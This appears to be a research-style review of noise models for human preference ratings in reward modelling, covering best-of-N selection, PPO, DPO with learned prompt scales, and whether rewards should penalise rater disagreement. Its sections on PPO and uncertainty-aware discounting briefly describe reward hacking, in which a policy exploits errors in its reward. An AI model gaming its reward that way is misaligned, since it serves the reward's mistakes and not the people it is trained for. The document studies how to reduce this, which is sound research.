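Random labels reverse some preferences, but the reversals cancel out on average. If half the labels are random, the average label for each pair moves halfway towards zero but keeps its sign. The model can still learn which response is better, though from a weaker signal. In the experiment, it scored 75.7 per cent on RewardBench.

With a quarter of the labels random, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but accuracy fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench. Afsharrad and colleagues nonetheless say that performance matches the baseline at this noise level. Some of the fall may be chance, since results varied by about as much when the share of labels shifted by one grade changed. In the reasoning category, accuracy was 72.6 per cent when three-quarters of the labels were shifted and 88.1 per cent when all were.

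These experiments suggest that a constant-noise model can rank responses well despite a good deal of noise, as long as the noise affects all inputs equally. They don't show whether the ordinal loss explains this result, because Afsharrad and colleagues did not train a Bradley-Terry model on the corrupted labels.

### Choosing a noise model

A constant σ is the sensible default when each response has only one rating and there is no record of who gave it. Adding a small random-answer component is an easy safeguard against careless ratings, and a developer can estimate its size from inputs with an obvious answer. For example, if 2 per cent of ratings give a plainly correct sum a 1, and careless raters use all five grades equally, about 10 per cent of ratings are random.

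If the dataset identifies its raters, it makes sense to model differences between them before letting σ depend on the input. The order matters most when developers don't assign raters at random. If specialists grade code and hurried crowdworkers grade poems, a model without rater terms will treat the crowdworkers' carelessness as disagreement about poetry. The data can separate these two explanations only if some raters grade both code and poems. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) estimates each item's difficulty alongside each rater's accuracy, so a hard item does not automatically make its raters look unreliable.

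An input-dependent σ is worth adding if it still lowers the log loss on new inputs after these adjustments. Starting with a few variables, such as the type of task or the difference in length, keeps the risk small. On a dataset the size of MultiPref, one unnecessary variable would raise the held-out loss by about 0.00001 per rating, compared with 0.05 for the full variance output. A few variables would miss subtler causes of disagreement, but a developer could check whether each variable's effect is plausible.

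## Tests in policy training and response selection

A better noise model can lower the log loss on held-out ratings without improving what a language model writes. To test whether the writing improves, researchers have to use the reward model as developers would, either to pick the best of several responses or to train a policy (the language model that writes the responses). Reward errors matter more here than in a test on held-out pairs because selection and training both favour high-scoring responses, including those scored too high by mistake.

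### How optimisation magnifies reward errors

Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model scores each with an independent normal error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 1.8 too high on average. With 64 responses, it will be about 2.3 too high. Choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm if all the responses are equally good, but it can if some are worse and their scores have larger errors.

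Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse this problem for best-of-N. They write the expected true reward of the selected response as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du,

where Q(u) is the average true reward of responses at quantile u of the reward model's scores. When N is 64, nearly half the weight falls on the top 1 per cent of scores. A reward model can therefore be accurate on most pairs and still select badly.

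If all errors are normal with the same spread, increasing N never lowers the expected true reward. But if the spread depends on the true reward, Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the true reward of the selected response approaches the level at which errors are most variable, even if that level is worse than a random choice. A response with true reward r needs an error of s − r to reach a score of s. If v is the standard deviation of the error, the main term in the log-probability of this error is −(s − r)²/(2v²), and when s is very high, v affects this term much more than r does.

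For example, suppose half the candidates are good, with a true reward of 1 and v = 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of −1 and v = 2. A response that scores 2 has a 79 per cent chance of being good. One that scores 6 is almost certainly bad, because an error of 7 with v = 2 is much more likely than an error of 5 with v = 1.

Gui and colleagues simulated six settings in which worse responses had larger errors. In four of them, increasing N eventually lowered the quality of the selected response, in the worst case below that of a random choice. One reward model that failed in this way still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly. On real responses with checkable answers, failures at high scores were rare, and all occurred in code generation.

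These results concern the reward model's error v, not the rater noise σ. The two are related when ratings are scarce. If a reward model learned a response's mean from four ratings alone, the standard deviation of its error would be σ/2, so a contested response with σ = 2 would have four times the error of one with σ = 0.5. With hundreds of ratings, the error would be small for both, but people would still disagree about the contested response.

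Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, and it also responds to the size of the rewards. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ gives the original probabilities and c is the coefficient of the penalty, the best policy under the learned reward is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/c).

Suppose two responses were equally likely at first and c is 1. With a reward gap of 0.41, which matches a 60–40 split among raters, the policy writes the higher-reward response 60 per cent of the time. If the reward model has inflated the gap to 3, the policy writes that response 95 per cent of the time.

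A policy can be more cautious where the reward is uncertain. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) simulates a choice between three options, in which the worst option has the least certain reward estimate. A policy that ignored the uncertainty had a 39 per cent chance of doing worse than a uniformly random choice, compared with 0.15 per cent for a policy that allowed for it. The simulation used the correct variances, which a developer would have to estimate. The paper also notes that the policy that ignores uncertainty may achieve a higher reward when the estimates are accurate.

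### Quantile rewards in best-of-N and PPO

A heteroscedastic reward model offers a simple way to be cautious. Instead of the mean μ, a developer can use a quantile of the latent judgement as the reward:

r_q = μ + Φ⁻¹(q)σ.

This is the level that a share q of raters fall below. At q = 0.5 it equals the mean, and at q = 0.1 it is μ − 1.28σ, which 90 per cent of raters exceed. The earlier divisive response, with a mean of 1 and a noise scale of 2, and the safe one, with 0.5 for both, change places as q falls:

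| Quantile q | Reward of the divisive response | Reward of the safe response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.56 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | −1.56 | −0.14 |

The order of responses at any fixed quantile, including the median, stays the same under every increasing change of scale. Best-of-N selection by quantile therefore avoids Bond and Lang's objection to comparing means. But the developer has to choose the quantile q, and that choice determines whether enthusiastic or critical raters count for more.

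Fang and colleagues tested quantile rewards in best-of-N selection. A 1-billion-parameter language model wrote 64 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts, and 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref selected among up to 64 of them. UltraRM, a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, provided the gold scores for the selected responses. The models with anchors beat all the baselines. Lower quantiles gave higher average gold scores, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that penalising uncertainty makes selection more reliable.

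As in the accuracy tests, σ may mainly reflect how hard the automatic anchor scores are to predict, so the result doesn't show that people prefer less contested responses. Subtracting σ would then steer selection away from responses whose rewards are likely to be wrong, much as the theory of Gui and colleagues recommends. That is a good reason to use a low quantile, but it has little to do with human disagreement.

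The gold standard is also a single automatic scorer, so it cannot show when half the readers love a response and half dislike it. Its scores can also differ from human judgments. On the human preferences in PPE-P, the 3-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors was slightly less accurate than Bradley-Terry with soft labels, yet the anchored models won in best-of-N.

Fang and colleagues also trained the 1-billion-parameter model with PPO on 20,000 prompts and scored its responses to the same 500 held-out prompts. In best-of-N, the plain Gaussian model and the soft-label and majority-label Bradley-Terry models had performed about equally well. In PPO, gold scores soon fell with the Gaussian and majority-label models but remained stable with the anchored models. Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward. They don't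 report the same quick decline for the soft-label model, so adding a variance without anchors seems to have made PPO less stable than keeping the vote shares as soft labels.

The difference between the best-of-N and PPO results may come from the size of the rewards. Without anchors, the votes don't determine the scale of μ and σ, and majority labels also produce larger reward gaps than soft labels. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL coefficient, which Fang and colleagues set to 0.02 for all models. They report no step that puts the rewards on a common scale. If there was none, the KL penalty may have been weaker relative to the reward for some models than for others. Matching the spread of rewards across models, or comparing policies that had moved equally far from the original model, would show how much of the anchored models' stability remains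 after accounting for reward size.

### A prompt scale in preference optimisation

Khorasani and colleagues bring a varying scale into direct preference optimisation (DPO) and compare two ways of combining it with a margin for the strength of the preference. As before, Δ is the implicit reward gap, m is the margin (here 1, 2 or 3) and q is the prompt's scale, not a quantile. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), where t is one of two scores:

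| Version | Score t | Gap at which t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin outside the scale ("advantage-only") | Δ/q − m | mq |
| Margin inside the scale ("whole-residual") | (Δ − m)/q | m |

If a rater calls a response much better and the margin is 2, the first version requires a gap of 4 to reach t = 0 when q is 2, but only 1 when q is 0.5. Requiring larger gaps on prompts with larger scales makes sense if raters say "much better" only when a difference is large compared with the noise. But it is a strange way to prevent overconfidence on contested prompts, because the required gaps are largest there.

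The second version needs a gap of 2 in both cases, and the scale changes how strongly training pushes towards it. The size of the gradient with respect to Δ is

1 / (q(1 + e^t)).

When the gap equals the margin, the gradient is 1 for a scale of 0.5 and 0.25 for a scale of 2. When the gap exceeds the margin by 2, the gradient is 0.04 for the smaller scale and 0.13 for the larger one. A larger scale therefore reduces the pair's influence on training near the margin but makes that influence fade more slowly as the gap grows beyond it.

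Most prompts have only one pair of responses, so Khorasani and colleagues learn the scale, q, in a separate step. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups with q fixed at 1. They then use each policy to compute implicit reward gaps for the group left out of its training. A small network predicts q from 64 numbers that summarise the prompt and, in some versions, from the prompt's subject area. They train this network to minimise the whole-residual loss on the pooled gaps, with a penalty for moving q away from 1. They keep the predicted scales fixed while training the final policy.

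This step lowers q when the gap is larger than the margin and raises q when the gap is smaller. The network therefore learns to give large scales to prompts on which the auxiliary policies fell short of the stated preference, whatever the reason.

### What the learned scale adds

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. A Skywork reward model compared their responses with those of an ordinary DPO model, on one set of 400 prompts and another of 800. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with ties counted as half:

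| Method | 1B, 400 prompts | 1B, 800 prompts | 8B, 400 prompts | 8B, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, scale fixed at 1 | 50.5% | 50.6% | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Learned scale, margin outside | 58.3% | 56.9% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Learned scale, margin inside | 58.8% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Length-normalised, margin, scale fixed at 1 | – | – | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Length-normalised, learned scale, margin inside | 62.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 65.3% |
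| SimPO | 54.1% | 51.2% | 61.0% | 58.9% |

Length normalisation divides each response's implicit reward by the number of tokens in the response. SimPO, an earlier method, also normalises by length but uses neither preference strengths nor a prompt scale.

The two 8B rows with length normalisation best isolate the effect of the learned scale, because both policies use the same margins. The learned scale adds 6.0 points on the 400 prompts and 8.8 on the 800. In a direct comparison on the larger set, the policy with the learned scale won 57.7 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54.3 to 61.0. Its responses were slightly shorter on average than the DPO model's, so extra length doesn't explain the result.

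Without length normalisation, the learned scale with the margin inside adds only about 1 point for the 8B model but 8.3 and 5.3 points for the 1B model, so the benefit doesn't always depend on length normalisation. The 8B policy in this comparison also used a scale learned from the 1B auxiliary policies, which may have suited it less well. Neither placement of the margin is clearly better for the 1B model, where both versions share the same scale.

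Another test used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4.1 compared each 8B policy's answers with reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo, with an adjustment for length. The policy with the learned scale won 21.6 per cent of the time, against 17.8 per cent with the scale fixed at 1 and 16.4 per cent for DPO. Most of the improvement over DPO on this benchmark therefore comes from the learned scale.

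These comparisons are stronger evidence for a varying scale than the accuracy tests, because they include a matching model with a constant scale. But the confidence intervals account only for the choice of prompts. Each of these policies comes from one training run, and another run could give a different margin. The learned scale also needs five auxiliary policies, so the methods don't use equal amounts of computation.

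The comparison also doesn't show that the scale has to match the prompt, because part of the improvement may come from stronger training. If half the prompts had a scale of 0.5 and half had a scale of 2, the geometric mean would be 1, but the average gradient at the margin would be 25 per cent larger than with a constant scale. Shuffling the fitted scales among the prompts would test this, since it would keep the same scales but remove their connection with the prompts.

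### Whether the scale measures disagreement

Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted scale may not be annotation noise, and one of their experiments gives strong reason to doubt that it is. In an earlier version, they trained a network to predict the spread of individual raters' grades on each pair, and turned its predictions into scales. Across 36,299 comparisons, the correlation between the predicted and actual spread was only 0.015 when the network was given the prompt, and 0.027 when it was also given features of the two responses.

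Policies trained with these scales still did well. With the margin inside the scale and only the prompt as input, the 1B policy won 56.0 per cent of comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts and 54.4 per cent on 800. A second training run, compared with its own DPO model, won 55.1 per cent on 800. The method with the scale fixed at 1 had won about half. Training with a scale that barely predicts disagreement thus gave much of the main method's improvement, so the improvement probably didn't come from measuring disagreement accurately. Khorasani and colleagues likewise say that a useful policy is not evidence that they recovered the noise.

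They also checked whether the strength of a preference predicts agreement among raters. For each HelpSteer3 pair with at least three judgements, they set one rater aside and kept the case if the others all preferred the same response. The rater set aside agreed with the others 96.4 per cent of the time when their average strength was at most 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3, and every time when it was higher.

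Strong preferences are therefore more reproducible, which supports using them in training. But constant noise would produce the same pattern, as with the repeated ratings. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot distinguish a large reward gap from low noise.

Raters in these data also rarely disagreed about direction. The check covered 7,165 judgements from 2,467 pairs. If each pair had three raters, the counts imply that 118 pairs, or about 5 per cent, had a lone dissenter and the rest were unanimous. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences far more often in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, although they defined them differently. A learned scale has fewer contested pairs to learn from in HelpSteer3, so a test on MultiPref might give a different result.

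### Should a reward penalise disagreement?

Even with a perfect estimate of σ, a developer would still have to decide how to use it. The argument for penalizing divisive responses is that a system with no information about its user has to give one answer, and an answer that some people strongly dislike may do more harm than a duller one. In the example, far more raters strongly dislike the divisive response than the safe one. For medical advice or a message to thousands of customers, avoiding strong dislike could justify a lower average rating.

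*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* adds that disagreement may indicate that the reward itself is wrong. The paper reports up to 93.6 per cent less reward hacking when the reward for an action is reduced if annotators or value networks disagree about it. But the annotators were simulated and the tasks were gridworlds and robot simulations, so the result can't show that human disagreement about text signals an error in the reward.

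Critics of a penalty can reply that raters often disagree for legitimate reasons. Careful raters differ over creative writing, how much detail to give and whether to refuse a request, and a policy that avoids whatever divides them may become bland. Suppose that complying with a risky request and refusing it each have a mean of 0 and a noise scale of 1.5, while a vague answer that nobody likes much has a mean of −0.2 and a noise scale of 0.5. At q = 0.1, the vague answer gets −0.84 and the other two get −1.92, so the system chooses the vague one. Fang and colleagues themselves warn that merging votes into majority labels can cause preference collapse, a loss of diversity in what the model expresses. A low quantile could have a similar effect even if training kept every vote.

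A penalty on σ also penalises unusually high ratings in the same way as unusually low ones. If every rater puts one response at 1 on the latent scale, while 80 per cent put another at 1 and 20 per cent put it at 4, the second response has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Its reward at q = 0.1 is therefore 0.06, compared with 1 for the first, even though no rater thinks it is worse and a fifth think it is much better. The formula is based on a normal curve, which extends as far below the mean as above it. The actual 10th percentile is 1 for both responses, so a model with a separate probability for each grade could avoid this mistake.

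But a penalty doesn't always favour the majority's choice. If judgements are independent, 60 per cent of raters prefer the divisive response in the earlier example, but a reward at q = 0.1 selects the safe one. The penalty protects people who would have disliked the divisive response, but the larger group who would have preferred it gets a response they like less.

Banerjee and colleagues' experiments show how easily the two reasons for caution can be confused. One version measures uncertainty by the spread among ten identically configured reward models, which reflects the instability of training. Another asks a language model to represent a diverse population and give a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value, with a wider range if people would disagree. Both versions use the same penalty to discourage the policy from moving towards high-variance responses. In the second version, the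 true reward is defined as the middle of the range, so a wide range doesn't indicate whether the estimated average is biased. Policies trained with the penalty had less variable rewards, but that alone doesn't make their responses better for readers.

It seems more sensible to keep the two penalties separate. A developer can subtract the reward model's uncertainty, estimated for example from an ensemble, whenever selection might exploit the model's errors. A penalty on rater noise should depend on the task. A user who dislikes a poem can easily ask for another, and a system could offer two styles instead of one safe compromise. When disagreement comes from an ambiguous request, a clarifying question may serve the user better than an answer with a low σ.

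Human ratings could show which kind of uncertainty a low quantile is removing. Researchers could select responses at q = 0.5 and q = 0.1 and have several people grade each one. If the lower quantile raised the average grade, σ would be helping to correct errors in the reward. If it made both very low and very high grades rarer without raising the average, the penalty would be giving up some high grades to avoid low ones. A single automated judge could not detect this second effect, because it gives each response only one score.
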